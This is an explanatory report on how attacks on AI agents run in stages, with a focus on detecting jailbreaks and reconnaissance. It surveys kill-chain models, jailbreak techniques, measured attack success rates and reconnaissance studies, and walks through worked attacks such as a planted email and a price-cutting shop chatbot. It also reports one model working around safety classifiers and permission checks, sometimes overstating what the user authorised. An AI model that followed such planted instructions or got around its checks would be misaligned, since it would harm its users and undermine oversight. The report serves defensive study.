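# Detecting the jailbreak and reconnaissance stages of attacks on AI agents

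## What are the stages of an attack on an AI agent?

An AI agent is a language model that carries out tasks by calling tools such as mail, files, databases or a command line. Because it acts on text, anyone who can get text to it has some chance of steering it. Such attacks often run in stages. The attacker gets instructions to the model, breaks the limits set by its training and its operator (the jailbreak), finds out which tools and data it can reach (reconnaissance), and only then steals, spends or destroys something. Security researchers call this sequence a kill chain, and a defender may be able to interrupt it at any stage. The jailbreak and reconnaissance both come before the harm, so a defender who could reliably recognise either would have a chance to stop the rest of the attack.

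### How an agent works

The word "agent" has no settled definition. The Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), a brief from an industry body of AI developers, defines an agent as a system that pursues a user's goals with external tools. In the Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), six national cyber agencies list an agent's parts as a language model, external tools, external data sources, memory and a planning workflow. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls the tools and the code that connects them to the model "scaffolding".

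That code runs a loop. It sends the model a single text containing the operator's standing instructions, the user's request and whatever has happened so far. The model replies with either an answer or a request to use a tool. If it requests a tool, the code runs the tool, adds the result to the end of the text and sends the full text back to the model. A tool call is one such request, together with its arguments and result. A session is one run from first input to last action, and a trace is the record of a session.

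The important step is adding the tool's result to the text the model reads. If a user asks for a summary of the morning's mail, the agent searches the inbox and reads a dozen messages, and by then most of the text in the model's context may come from people the user has never met. The Frontier Model Forum notes that because tools return content directly into the model's context, a compromised tool can also feed the model instructions.

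### Why instructions and data run together

Prompt injection means putting an attacker's instructions into the text the model reads. In direct injection, the attacker types them as the agent's user. In indirect injection, the attacker plants them in a web page, email or document that an agent may later fetch.

The name "prompt injection" recalls SQL injection, an older attack in which someone types database commands into a web form and the database executes them. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (2025), David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, argues that the comparison is misleading. A database engine treats commands and stored values differently, so programmers can tell it to treat an input as a value whatever the input contains. A language model doesn't make this distinction, because it only predicts the next piece of text from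 the text so far. David C gives the example of a recruiter's system that scores CVs, which may obey instructions that a candidate hides in a CV.

Developers try to supply the missing boundary by labelling each part of the text as coming from the system, the user or a tool, and training the model to rank these sources. OpenAI's *Improving instruction hierarchy in frontier LLMs* (2026) ranks system instructions first, then developer, user and tool, and says the model should ignore commands inside tool output. The training raised a small model's score from 0.84 to 0.95 out of 1 on OpenAI's own test of conflicts between system and user instructions, but its score on conflicts between system and developer instructions stayed at 0.86.

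*Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) offers one explanation for the remaining failures. The researchers trained classifiers to identify, from a model's internal activity, which role the model assigns to each piece of text. The training examples were identical passages wrapped in different labels, so the classifiers could learn only the effect of the label. When the researchers labelled text written in the style of a user as tool output, the models' internal activity still represented it mostly as user text. Across 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak a file, the attacks succeeded 2% of the time where this confusion was lowest and 70% of the time where it was highest. When the researchers removed the imitated style from one kind of attack but kept its argument, success fell from 61% to 10%, which suggests that the style helped cause the attacks to succeed.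 On this account, the model infers a text's source largely from its style, which an attacker can control.

David C thinks that prompt injection may never be fixed the way SQL injection can be. He calls the model an "inherently confusable deputy", after an older class of flaw in which a privileged program acts on behalf of someone with fewer privileges. The software around a model can still enforce hard limits. The Frontier Model Forum describes one design, CaMeL, which turns the user's request into restricted code and tracks where every piece of data came from, so that fetched text cannot silently take over the commands. Such limits make an agent somewhat less useful, and one that must read strangers' mail and act on it will still have some exposure. It therefore also matters what happens after an injection succeeds.

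### The original kill chain

The term "kill chain" comes from the US armed forces, whose targeting doctrine has six steps: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. A failure at any step interrupts the whole process. *Intelligence-Driven Computer Network Defense* (Hutchins, Cloppert and Amin, 2011), a paper from the defence contractor Lockheed Martin, applied the idea to network intrusions, in which the intruder has to complete every step and the defender tries to stop them at one.

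The intrusion kill chain divides an intrusion into seven phases. In reconnaissance, the intruder researches and chooses targets, often by collecting email addresses and personal connections from conference pages and mailing lists. In weaponization, the intruder combines an exploit with a remote-control program, typically inside an ordinary-looking document. Delivery brings this package to the target, and exploitation triggers the code. Installation gives the intruder lasting access to the machine. In command and control, the infected machine contacts a server that the intruder runs, and the intruder starts controlling the machine manually. In the last phase, actions on objectives, the intruder usually copies data out.

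Conventional incident response began after the exploit had run, which Hutchins and colleagues thought inevitably made defenders late. An alarm in one phase also implies that the earlier phases have already succeeded, so analysts should reconstruct those phases and add defences there for next time. This works because intruders return and reuse parts of earlier attacks. In their example, defenders block a delivery in December and discover a previously unknown exploit in the process. In March the intruder returns with new packaging and a new delivery route but the same exploit, which the defenders now know.

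The paper also lists what a defender could do in each phase, from detecting and denying to deceiving. For reconnaissance, it lists only that website statistics might reveal it and a firewall might block it. Someone who reads public web pages about a company leaves little trace on the company's own machines.

### The seven stages of promptware

*The Promptware Kill Chain* (Schneier, Brodt and colleagues, 2026) adapted the scheme to language models. It defines promptware as prompts that act as malware inside an application built on a language model, and prompt injection is only the first stage. An invented example shows how the stages fit together. A clerk at a building firm has an email assistant that reads the inbox, searches the firm's shared files, keeps notes from one day to the next and sends mail.

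The attack begins with initial access, which is the injection. The attacker poses as a supplier and sends the clerk a message containing a passage meant for the assistant, in print too faint for a person to notice. The clerk asks the assistant for a summary of the morning's mail. Without the clerk clicking on anything, the assistant opens the message with a tool call, and the passage enters the model's input.

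The next stage is the jailbreak, which Schneier and colleagues call privilege escalation. It gets a model to do what its training or its operator's instructions tell it to refuse. The firm has instructed the assistant never to send files to outside addresses, but the passage leads the model to treat that rule as not applying to the current task. Schneier and colleagues compare this to an intruder moving from an ordinary account to an administrator's. The comparison is loose in one respect, because the assistant gains no new permissions. It could already send mail, and the jailbreak changes only how the model will use that ability.

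The passage then has the assistant check which tools it has, which folders it can search, and whether outgoing mail needs the clerk's approval. This is reconnaissance, which means finding out which tools, data, permissions and limits an agent has in order to choose the next step. The attacker doesn't need to see the answers, because they become part of the model's context and the rest of the passage contains instructions for each case.

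In the persistence stage, the assistant saves a version of the instructions in its long-term notes, which it reads at the start of every session, so deleting the email no longer helps. If the saved note also tells the assistant to check a certain web page each morning for new instructions, the attack reaches the command and control stage, and the attacker can change the plan without sending another message. The paper treats this stage as optional.

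In lateral movement, the attack spreads to other people and systems. The assistant adds the faint passage to its replies to colleagues, and their assistants read it. The last stage is actions on objective, in which the assistant searches the shared files for payroll records and bank details and mails them to the attacker.

Other researchers have adopted the scheme but differ on where reconnaissance belongs. *The Anatomy of a Prompt Injection* (2026) breaks an injection into its component parts and treats reconnaissance as one kind of payload, often a request to list the available tools. *SoK: PIAtlas* (2026), a survey that classifies injections by technique, leaves reconnaissance out of its classification and treats it as part of an attack's life cycle. A filter might find a reconnaissance payload in the incoming message, whereas detecting a reconnaissance phase means looking at what the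 agent does afterwards. Both would be possible in the clerk's case, because the email contains the request and the trace records the searches it sets off.

### What changed between the two models

The two chains have the same number of stages and share several stage names, but they place reconnaissance at different points. In the Lockheed Martin model, the attacker does reconnaissance from outside, before entry. In the promptware model, it happens after the injection and jailbreak have succeeded, and the attacker's text uses the model's ability to reason about its own situation to carry it out. Schneier and colleagues point out that the next step of the attack can then be decided without alerting the victim.

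Moving reconnaissance into the agent's session helps defenders. They can't see an attacker's research on public web pages, but the agent's operator can record the agent listing its tools or trying one folder after another. David C suggests more generally that failed tool calls could reveal an attack early, because attackers will probably have to refine their attacks. Attackers can still do the older kind of research, for instance by studying a product's documentation, and an attacker who already knows what the assistant can do has less need to ask it.

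Reconnaissance was also a late addition. The first version of the group's research paper had five stages: initial access, privilege escalation, persistence, lateral movement and actions on objective. The revision added reconnaissance and command and control. Neither of these added stages appears in the two demonstrations that the group's article describes at greatest length. In one, a calendar invitation led Google's assistant to open a video call and stream video of the user. In the other, an email worm spread from one mail assistant to the next.

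The chain is meant as a tool for thinking, not a fixed taxonomy. Attackers may skip, merge or reorder stages, or run them at the same time, and none of the thirty-six attacks in the survey passed through all seven. In the older model, Hutchins and colleagues could say that a single countermeasure breaks the chain because the intruder has to get through every phase. That inference is weaker here, because blocking an optional stage stops only the attacks that depend on it, and a detector that relies on reconnaissance will miss an attack that has none.

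### Two settings

The clerk's assistant is an example of one of two settings, the one in which an attacker hijacks an agent against its user or owner. NIST, the US standards institute, calls the indirect version "agent hijacking", where the attacker places instructions in data that the agent takes in. The attack can also be direct, as when a customer persuades a shop's sales agent to break the shop's rules. The customer is then the agent's user, and the shop is the victim.

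In the other setting, the agent's own user turns it against third parties, for example by having a coding agent break into another company's network. The Frontier Model Forum treats this as a separate problem from agent security, and the early stages of the attack differ. The attacker writes the request, so they don't need to sneak instructions in. The jailbreak has to overcome the developer's training and safeguards rather than a user's wishes. The agent carries out reconnaissance on the victim's machines, which resembles the first phase of the Lockheed Martin chain.

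The settings also differ in who can monitor for attacks. A firm whose assistant has been hijacked can defend itself by inspecting every tool call. When the user is the attacker, they may control the computer the agent runs on, so monitoring falls mainly to the company that serves the model and to the eventual victim. A detection result from one setting therefore does not apply to the other without further evidence.

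### How to measure a check

A runtime check is any automatic test of an agent's inputs, internal activity, tool calls or outputs while the agent is working. It may be a fixed rule, such as an alarm whenever the agent opens a certain file, or a classifier trained on past attacks. The Frontier Model Forum mentions classifiers on the model's input, output and internal activations, and notes that the code running the agent's loop is a natural place for monitoring, since every action passes through it.

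Four measures describe how well a check works. The detection rate is the share of attacks that it flags. The false-alarm rate is the share of harmless sessions, or harmless steps, that it flags. Precision is the share of alarms that are real attacks. The base rate is the share of all sessions that are attacks, and it describes the traffic, not the check. Suppose that an operator runs a check on 10,000 sessions, of which 100 are attacks:

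| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Harmless sessions | 198 | 9,702 | 9,900 |
| All sessions | 288 | 9,712 | 10,000 |

The base rate is 1%. The check catches 90 of the 100 attacks, a detection rate of 90%, and flags 198 of the 9,900 harmless sessions, a false-alarm rate of 2%. Even with these rates, only 90 of the 288 alarms are real, so precision is about 31% and people responding to alarms will find nothing wrong more than two-thirds of the time.

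The general relation is:

precision = (detection rate × base rate) ÷ (detection rate × base rate + false-alarm rate × (1 − base rate))

If only 10 of the 10,000 sessions are attacks, instead of 100, the same check's precision drops to about 4%. Its error rates haven't changed, but it now catches nine attacks and wrongly flags about 200 harmless sessions, which is 2% of them. A test set in which half the sessions are attacks would hide this problem, because precision there would be about 98%.

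It also matters whether a false-alarm rate is per step or per session. If a check wrongly flags one harmless step in a thousand and its errors are independent, it will raise at least one false alarm in about 5% of harmless fifty-step sessions.

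## How does a jailbreak work against an agent?

Schneier and colleagues call the jailbreak privilege escalation, meaning that it gets the model to use capabilities it already has but would otherwise refuse to use. A jailbreak gets past either the developer's training, which teaches the model to refuse requests the developer considers harmful, or the operator's instructions, which forbid further things in a particular product.

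Anthropic sells the same model with two sets of limits. As *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains, Fable is open to everyone and has strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology, while organisations have to apply for access to Mythos. An attacker who got past Fable's safeguards would reach abilities that Anthropic reserves for vetted customers. Those safeguards include separate classifiers that block exchanges, so the attacker may have to defeat both the classifiers and the model's own refusals.

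A model's refusal is a learned tendency that varies with the wording of the request, unlike an operating system's permission check, which runs in code and gives the same answer every time. Any particular jailbreak works less well as developers update their models and filters, but Schneier and colleagues think the underlying weakness remains, because sufficiently hostile wording can still get past safety training.

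### Jailbreak and prompt injection

People often use "jailbreaking" and "prompt injection" interchangeably. Simon Willison, the programmer who coined "prompt injection", objected to this in *Prompt injection and jailbreaking are not the same thing* (2024). He defines prompt injection as an attack on an application that combines untrusted text with its developer's trusted instructions, and jailbreaking as an attack on the safety filters built into the model itself. Someone who persuades a standalone model to explain how to make napalm has jailbroken it without injecting anything. An email that asks an assistant to find the latest sales figures and forward them to a stranger is a prompt injection, but it may not contain a jailbreak.

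Schneier and colleagues separate prompt injection from jailbreaking by stage. Injection ends once the attacker's text is in the model's context, and the jailbreak is whatever then gets that text past a boundary that would otherwise block it. This differs from Willison's definition when an attack overrides the operator's rules. If the passage in the clerk's email overrides the ban on outside addresses, Schneier and colleagues would call that a jailbreak, but on Willison's definition it is prompt injection, because the ban is only more text in the prompt. Willison concedes that the categories overlap, since many chat products implement their safety features as instructions in the prompt. The division by stage suits detection better, because the arrival of a text and the change in the model's behaviour are separate events in a trace.

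One text can do both jobs, as the passage in the clerk's email does. *The Anatomy of a Prompt Injection* cites Shen and colleagues (2024), who analyzed 1,405 circulating jailbreaks and identified prompt injection and privilege escalation as distinct strategies that attackers can combine in a single prompt.

The distinction matters to anyone buying a detector because, Willison warns, a product trained on known jailbreaks may block a request for a napalm recipe disguised as a grandmother's bedtime story but let through the request to forward sales figures, which reads like ordinary office work.

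### The main techniques

*SoK: Systematizing LLM Prompt Security* (Hong, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reviews 272 papers and classifies attacks by what the attacker does and which model weakness each method exploits. Much of what it describes falls into six families, which attackers can combine.

The oldest technique tells the model to disregard its earlier instructions. It works when a model gives weight to text because it reads like a command, regardless of who wrote it. OpenAI trains models to rank the sources of their instructions, a defense aimed directly at this family of attacks.

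A jailbreak can use a persona to change the role the model plays, or false authority to change who it thinks is asking. An attacker may ask the model to play a character who has no rules, and the model's skill at staying in character then works against its training. Against agents, a claim of authority may be more useful. *The Anatomy of a Prompt Injection* describes an authorised test of an account-management system in which several agents passed work to one another. The tester's message posed as an internal task and claimed that a security diagnostic was under way. This persuaded the receiving agent to run a database lookup with a malicious argument. A model usually can't check such claims, and honest security testers make them too. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which share one underlying model, reports that the model accepts unverifiable claims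 of authorisation somewhat more readily than the earlier Claude Opus 5.

Attackers can disguise a request using ciphers, program code, pictures made of characters or less common languages. Hong and colleagues note that learned refusals carry over poorly to unusual formats. A filter that looks for forbidden words may also miss the request. A capable model can still decode it, though a weaker one may fail to. When Hong and colleagues ran 16 attacks of various kinds against Ministral-8B, a small open model, it gave harmful answers 25% of the time, compared with 55% when they asked plainly. In some cases, the model couldn't make sense of the rewritten request. A low success rate can therefore reflect the model's limited ability, and a more capable successor might be easier to attack in the same way.

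Some jailbreaks append an optimised suffix to a harmful request. To produce the suffix, a program starts with a string of characters, calculates which substitutions would make a compliant answer more likely, and repeats the process many times. The resulting string often looks like gibberish. The calculation requires access to a model's internals, but in 2023 researchers found suffixes that also worked on other models. Against hosted models, attackers can use a slower, related method in which a second language model rewrites the request after each failure.

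In gradual persuasion, the attacker spreads the request over a conversation, asking for slightly more each turn until the forbidden answer looks like a natural continuation. Checking one message at a time is not enough, because the model interprets each new message in the context of earlier ones that the attacker has shaped. The technique needs a live exchange, so it suits an attacker who is the agent's user better than one who plants an email for the agent to read later.

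An attacker can hide the overall aim of a task from the model by splitting the task into parts that look harmless. Trajectory Labs, a testing firm that Anthropic hired, tried to get Fable 5.1 to reproduce exploits for publicly documented vulnerabilities. In ten of the sessions that the firm reported as possible breaks, the testers asked only for defensive or educational pieces such as fixes, verification tests and small utilities, and never showed the model the target. Six of these sessions produced no working exploit. In the other four, the testers got a working exploit only with help from a less capable model, which supplied the critical steps. Anthropic's policy allows each of these requests, so strictly speaking the model did not fulfill any request that it should have refused.

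### What changes when the model can act

Much jailbreak research concerns chatbots, whose output is text. In 2024, Willison thought the most common risk from a jailbreak was an embarrassing screenshot. An agent's output may be a tool call, and a harmful call does damage as soon as the software runs it. A product can check a chatbot's answer and hold it back, but Hong and colleagues point out that an output check cannot undo a tool action that has already run. A useful check therefore has to happen after the model requests a tool call and before the tool runs. Hong and colleagues also note that a model may behave less safely when it fills in the arguments of a tool call than when it replies in conversation, and that products may filter those arguments less carefully.

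A successful jailbreak may also affect later steps. The agent's loop resends the whole session to the model before each decision, so the model sees the jailbreak text again, now followed by evidence that it complied. Planted text can also tell the assistant to wait for a later, unrelated message from the user before acting. However, a model that has accepted a false premise may still refuse a later step that looks worse, and a long attack gives it more opportunities to refuse.

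Many harmful actions need no jailbreak. An office agent forwards files, changes prices and deletes records as part of its job, so whether one of these actions is an attack can depend entirely on who asked for it. *The Anatomy of a Prompt Injection* calls the misuse of such actions "capability abuse" and separates it from "alignment bypass", in which the attacker has to overcome a refusal. Its main example of capability abuse is EchoLeak, a 2025 flaw in Microsoft's Copilot assistant. Instructions in an email could make Copilot leak data from its current context, using only access it already had. Schneier and colleagues also accept that injection alone may be enough when the attacker wants something the model would normally do.

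The attacker had to jailbreak the clerk's assistant only because the firm had a rule against sending files to outside addresses. Without that rule, the attacker could have used the same email to ask for the payroll records directly. An explicit rule therefore helps even if an attacker can persuade the model to break it, because the attacker has to try, and a defender can look for that attempt.

### How vulnerable current models are

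A jailbreak's success rate depends on the requests, the number of attempts and the method of judging success. Hong and colleagues showed the effect of the judging method by grading one set of saved answers twice with the same automated judge. The judge marked 83% to 94% of the answers as harmful when given the attacker's rewritten prompt for comparison, depending on which helper model had written the attack, but only 3% to 18% when given the original harmful question.

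Their main test put 100 harmful requests, drawn from three public test sets, to six commercial models. They used 16 attacks that need only public access, without added defences, and a different judge that looked only at the answer. The table gives the share of answers that this judge considered harmful:

| Model | Plain request | Average of 16 attacks | Strongest attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0% | 4.7% | 41.8% |
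| Gemini 3 Flash | 3% | 9.2% | 36.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 1% | 11.0% | 68.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 12% | 38.9% | 94.0% |
| Doubao Seed 1.6 Flash | 26% | 46.1% | 86.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 20% | 49.2% | 91.0% |

The last column matters most for security because an attacker can choose the method. GPT-5.2 resisted most of the fixed rewritings almost completely, but an automated search that kept altering its prompts succeeded on two in five requests. The models had no tools and each attack had to succeed within a single message, so the figures don't measure attacks on agents or gradual persuasion. Developers have since released newer models.

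The results for Fable 5.1, from September 2026, are much better. Testers working with Anthropic attacked the model with its production safeguards on. Trajectory Labs spent about 74 hours and more than 6,500 requests on its exploit tasks, and got no working exploit from Fable 5.1 alone. Another firm, 10a Labs, ran over 6,700 prompts and couldn't produce anything an attacker could use as a weapon. The security firm Gray Swan used an automated attacker to try to get answers to 100 harmful questions and 100 that have both harmful and legitimate uses. It extracted useful information on two, both from the second group.

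Anthropic has found no "critical severity" jailbreak for Fable 5.1. It rates jailbreaks by how far they extend the attacker's abilities, how many tasks they work on, how easily someone can turn them into an attack and how easily others can find them. A critical one would score high on all four, so the finding doesn't rule out jailbreaks that are narrower or take more effort.

Fable 5.1 is less reliable without the production safeguards. Anthropic gave it plainly harmful requests in seven languages, with no jailbreak technique. Anthropic judged 94.7% of the model's responses without a system prompt harmless, compared with 96.3% for Opus 5. Fable 5.1's figure rose to 99.5% with the instructions that Anthropic uses in its own chat product. Anthropic deliberately graded strictly, and most of the gap with Opus 5 came from questions about illegal drugs. A firm that builds an agent on the bare model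 and writes no safety instructions may start closer to 94.7%.

Refusal can also get weaker from one model to the next. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published three weeks after the one for Fable 5.1, covers tests of the model as an agent that writes code and operates a computer, again without production safeguards. Opus 5.5 refused malicious requests less often than any other model in the comparison, but it was also the most willing to help with benign and dual-use security work. By contrast, Anthropic found that an earlier model, Claude Sonnet 5, refused malicious coding requests much more reliably than its predecessor but also refused more legitimate ones.

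0DIN, a company with its own scanner for jailbreak weaknesses, found 130 working jailbreaks for Claude Opus 4.7, 91 for Opus 4.8 and 11 for Fable 5, which suggests that successive models have improved. The last figure is a minimum, because testing stopped when Anthropic disabled Fable 5 in June 2026, citing a US export-control directive. 0DIN attributes the shutdown to a jailbreak that a researcher had published days earlier. Anthropic disputed the researcher's claim and, SecurityWeek reported, concluded that some of the published outputs hadn't come from Fable 5 and that the rest contained only general information that was already public. A screenshot of an answer that looks forbidden is weak evidence of a jailbreak until someone has checked which model produced it and whether it would help anyone do harm.

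For hijacked agents, the nearest measure of jailbreak success is the prompt injection success rate, which counts all cases where the agent follows planted instructions, including those where the attack didn't have to overcome a refusal. In tests of Opus 5 as a browser agent, no attack succeeded in 129 scenarios, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. In Gray Swan's more general test, attackers succeeded 2.0% of the time after 15 attempts.

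Older results show that repeated attempts can greatly increase an attacker's chance of success. In February 2026, as VentureBeat reported, a single attempt against Claude Opus 4.6 operating a graphical interface without safeguards succeeded 17.8% of the time, and the chance of at least one success reached 78.6% by the 200th attempt. If every attempt had had an independent 17.8% chance, the cumulative rate would have passed 78.6% by the eighth, so some cases must have been much harder than others. Repeated attempts also tend to leave a record.

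### What a jailbreak leaves in the record

The clearest sign of a jailbreak attempt is a series of refusals, each followed by a rephrased version of the same request. Trajectory Labs sent nearly 90 requests an hour, and Anthropic's automated attacker may call the model up to 400 times on a single task. Few ordinary users would rephrase a forbidden request that many times. Some attacks make far fewer calls. In Hong and colleagues' tests on commercial models, attacks that used a second language model averaged 3.7 logged calls per harmful request, some of which may have gone to helper models. Attacks that didn't use one averaged a single call.

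The refusals may also be missing from the conversation that finally succeeds. Anthropic's automated attacker can rewind to an earlier point after a block and try something else. A check that reads only the final conversation would miss the failed attempts, but the company serving the model could find them in its logs. That company can also compare accounts. Willison notes that OpenAI can monitor its whole user base for new attack patterns, whereas a firm running one assistant can compare only its own traffic.

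Another clue is a sudden change in compliance, where the model agrees to something it refused a few messages earlier or the agent breaks a rule it has followed all session. The change can be innocent, for example if the user has clarified the purpose of the request. Agents also sometimes break rules with no attacker involved. Anthropic's internal monitoring found Mythos 5.1 working around safety classifiers or broken permission checks to finish a user's task, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorised. These cases, together with even rarer ones in which the model launched helper agents with permission checks disabled, made up fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions.

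A defender can look for signs of odd encodings in the text itself, such as long encoded strings, characters that a model reads but a screen doesn't display, abrupt changes of language, or the gibberish of an optimised suffix. Some of these also occur in harmless material, since ordinary emails and program files often contain encoded data. This kind of check doesn't catch role-play or false claims of authority, because they use normal sentences.

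Some jailbreaks leave almost no trace. An attacker targeting the clerk's assistant can buy the same product, refine the message against their own copy and send only the version that works. The firm's logs would then contain one email and no refusals. Splitting a task can leave just as little trace. In the Trajectory Labs session that targeted Log4Shell, a well-known vulnerability from 2021, the testers had Fable 5.1 write some components as separate benign tasks in fresh conversations, and a different model wrote the part that aimed the attack. No single conversation contained the whole plan, and Fable 5.1's provider would have had no record of what the other model wrote.

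In capability abuse, the injected text requests something the agent normally does, so the agent complies without being jailbroken. A detector that relies on refusals or broken rules will therefore miss the attack, although the injected text and the agent's later tool calls may still be recognisable.

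## How does an attacker learn what an agent can do?

A jailbreak makes a model more likely to follow an attacker's instructions, but the attacker still has to ask for something the agent can do. An instruction to email the payroll file fails if the agent has no mail tool, can't open the payroll folder, or has to wait for a person to approve outgoing mail. Attackers use reconnaissance to find out what the agent can do. It can happen inside a hijacked session, in an ordinary conversation with the agent, on a website the agent visits, or on a copy of the agent that the victim never sees.

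### What an attacker wants to know

The list of tools matters most because it determines which kinds of harm are possible. A mail tool allows theft, a database tool that can write allows fraud, and a command line lets the attacker run their own programs. Schneier and colleagues rank running the attacker's code as the most severe outcome, partly because it can start a separate, conventional intrusion. Knowing what arguments each tool takes also helps the attacker. For example, the agent can send whole files if the mail tool accepts attachments, but has to copy the contents into a message if it accepts only text.

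The files and accounts an agent can reach determine which attacks are worth attempting. An assistant that can search the payroll folder is useful for theft, while one that can reach only the clerk's mailbox may be more useful for sending colleagues convincing messages in the clerk's name. Permissions matter too. An attacker with read access to supplier records can copy bank details, while one with write access can replace a supplier's account number with their own and wait for the firm to pay.

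To steal data, an attacker also needs a way to get it out. Willison lists three conditions for data theft through an agent, which Schneier and colleagues adopt: the agent reads untrusted text, has access to sensitive data and can communicate with the outside world. An attacker whose text has reached the model knows that the first condition is met, but may still have to find the data and an outgoing channel. That channel can be email, a public comment or a request to a website.

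An agent's memory and its approval rules affect how the attacker paces and disguises the attack. If the agent keeps notes between sessions, the attacker can plant an instruction and wait for a better moment. Otherwise, the attack has to finish in one session. If a person approves every outgoing email but nobody reviews edits to shared documents, the attacker will prefer a document that outsiders can read. If every action needs approval, the attacker has to make the harmful request look routine.

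### The shop chatbot

In *A Jailbroken GenAI Model Can Cause Substantial Harm*, Cohen, Bitton and Nassi (2024) showed how a single message could make a model do all of this work. Schneier and colleagues, including Nassi, consider it the first explicit demonstration of the reconnaissance stage.

The researchers built a chatbot for an online shop. When a customer typed a request, a language model drew up a plan using three tools, which wrote a database query, ran it and formatted the answer. The query-writing tool called the model with instructions that described two database tables. One listed products and prices, and the other customers' names, balances, addresses and phone numbers. If a customer asked for a watch under $200, the model wrote a query that searched the product table, and the chatbot returned the results.

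The attacker was an ordinary customer with access only to the chat window. They didn't know what instructions the model had, which tools it could use, what the database contained or what form the model's output had to take. Their message therefore contained general questions that would have suited almost any application, and the model worked through them in six steps:

1. **Jailbreak.** A role-play prompt from a public collection told the model to become a character with no rules.
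2. **Reading the context.** The message asked what job the model had been doing and what kind of output the application expected. The model replied that it helped customers of an online shop find and buy products.
3. **Listing the assets.** The message asked what private or sensitive information was in the model's context, and the model produced a list.
4. **Reasoning about possible harms.** The message asked for actions that would benefit the customer financially, might damage the system and would fit the expected output. The model suggested five, including changing prices and getting around security measures.
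5. **Choosing one.** The model picked the price change, reasoning that it resembled helping a customer with a purchase while reducing the shop's revenue.
6. **Acting.** The model wrote a database command that cut every price in the product table by 10%, and the application passed the command to the tool that runs queries.

As in the clerk's case, the attacker didn't need to see the answers, because the model worked through every question in a single reply. The table descriptions were in the model's instructions, so the reconnaissance also required no database queries, and the first command to reach the database was the harmful one.

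The model made up part of its list of assets. The list included credit card numbers, browsing histories and medical records, none of which appeared in the model's instructions. The attack still worked because the model chose an action that relied on the product table, which did exist. An attempt to steal the medical records would have returned nothing, so a model's account of its own situation can mislead an attacker.

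The experiment shows that the method can work, but Cohen and colleagues reported no success rate, only one worked example against their own laboratory application. They treated whether a real shop's database would accept the command as a separate issue. Giving the chatbot read-only access to the database would have prevented the price change, even though the model had completed the reconnaissance and chosen a harmful action.

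### Asking the assistant

An attacker may be able to learn much of what an agent can do by asking it, without a jailbreak. Akamai, which sells a firewall for AI applications, asked public chatbots on more than 170 websites simple questions. All the chatbots came from specialist vendors, and Akamai expected them to have better default protections than custom-built chatbots. Akamai asked single questions and didn't try to build trust over a longer conversation.

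| Subject of the question | Share answered | What the answers said |
|---|---|---|
| What the assistant can do | 85% | Tasks, products and workflows |
| What it must refuse | 40% | Types of forbidden request |
| Whether it can search documents | 54% | All said yes |
| Whether it can take in content from other systems, such as support tickets | 56% | 37% said yes |
| Whether it has access to private data | 73% | None said yes |
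| Whether it can act through tools | 45% | 24% said yes |

An agent's answers can help an attacker choose how to attack. For example, if an assistant automatically takes in support tickets, an outsider may be able to plant instructions by filing one. An attacker who sees a description of forbidden requests learns which wording to avoid. Akamai asked a smaller group of assistants for a list of tools, and half gave a list or something like one.

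Despite the high response rates, few assistants disclosed that they could take actions. Of the 45% that answered the question about tools, only 24% said they had any, or about 11% of all the assistants reviewed. The answers may also be wrong. None of the assistants said they had private data, but Akamai examined some by hand and concluded that they must have sensitive information to do the jobs they described.

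Akamai calls its results a lower bound, since a patient attacker could ask better questions. That is reasonable for the amount of information an attacker could extract, but Akamai didn't go on to attack the assistants, so the study can't show how much the answers would help. OpenClaw's *Discovery (AML.TA0008)*, a threat model page for an open-source agent project, includes attackers asking the agent to list its tools. It reports no specific protection against this but rates the remaining risk as low. The rating makes sense for a product whose code anyone can read, but a private agent connected to a firm's payment system has more information to protect.

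### Testing which tools work

An attacker with an accurate list of an agent's tools still doesn't know which calls will succeed. The software around the model may provide a command-line tool but block most commands, or provide a file tool that can open only one folder. *Comment and Control* (Fendley, Liu and colleagues, 2026) introduces JAW, a program that tests these limits directly.

The study covered agents inside automated workflows on two platforms, GitHub Actions and n8n. For example, a software project might have an agent that reads each new bug report and suggests a label. Anyone can file a bug report, but the agent may have the project's passwords and access keys. The attacker in the study is an outsider who can file such a report but has no special rights in the project.

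JAW first works out what an outsider must do to start the agent and how their text will appear in the model's input. It then records the tools that the workflow offers the model and tests them by intercepting the model's reply and substituting its own tool call, which the agent's software handles as if the model had requested it. This tests the limits that the software enforces separately from the model's willingness to make the call. JAW tests access to networks, files, other programs and outside services, and classes each call as allowed, denied or failed with an error. It uses the allowed calls to infer how far each tool's access extends.

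JAW found a flaw in Google's official GitHub workflow for Gemini. The workflow let the agent run only a short list of commands, and it withheld the access keys from the system settings given to programs the agent started. If an attacker had guessed at commands, an obvious one would have been refused, and another plausible one would have run without revealing the keys. JAW found that a permitted command could still reach the keys by another route. It then wrote a bug report that seemed to ask for routine diagnostic information, to make the agent post the keys in a public comment. Google has since fixed the flaw.

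JAW found that an outsider could hijack 4,174 of 112,568 GitHub workflows (3.7%), but only eight of 9,154 n8n templates. The GitHub sample included workflows without an agent, so the share among those with one must be higher. The vulnerable workflows used 15 popular building blocks, including official ones for Claude Code and Gemini, so a flaw in one block could expose many projects.

Fendley and colleagues also tested whether knowing the tools' limits made attacks more successful, using nine combinations of workflow and model. JAW got past the software's restrictions in all nine with this knowledge and in five without it. A version that also lacked information about how the attacker's text appeared in the prompt succeeded in eight, even though it had less information. With only three trials per combination, the effect on the success rate is uncertain. Where the full version and a reduced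 version both succeeded, the full version needed fewer attempts, probably because it wasted fewer on calls that the software would block.

### Watching which links an agent follows

An attacker can also learn about an agent from its choices. *Actions Speak Louder than Words* (Liang, Deng and colleagues, 2026) tested this with agents that search the web. The attacker adds a link labelled as further reading to a page the agent visits. The link leads to the attacker's site, which offers several references on different topics, each with its own address. Because the agent picks the reference most relevant to its task, the address it requests reveals something about that task.

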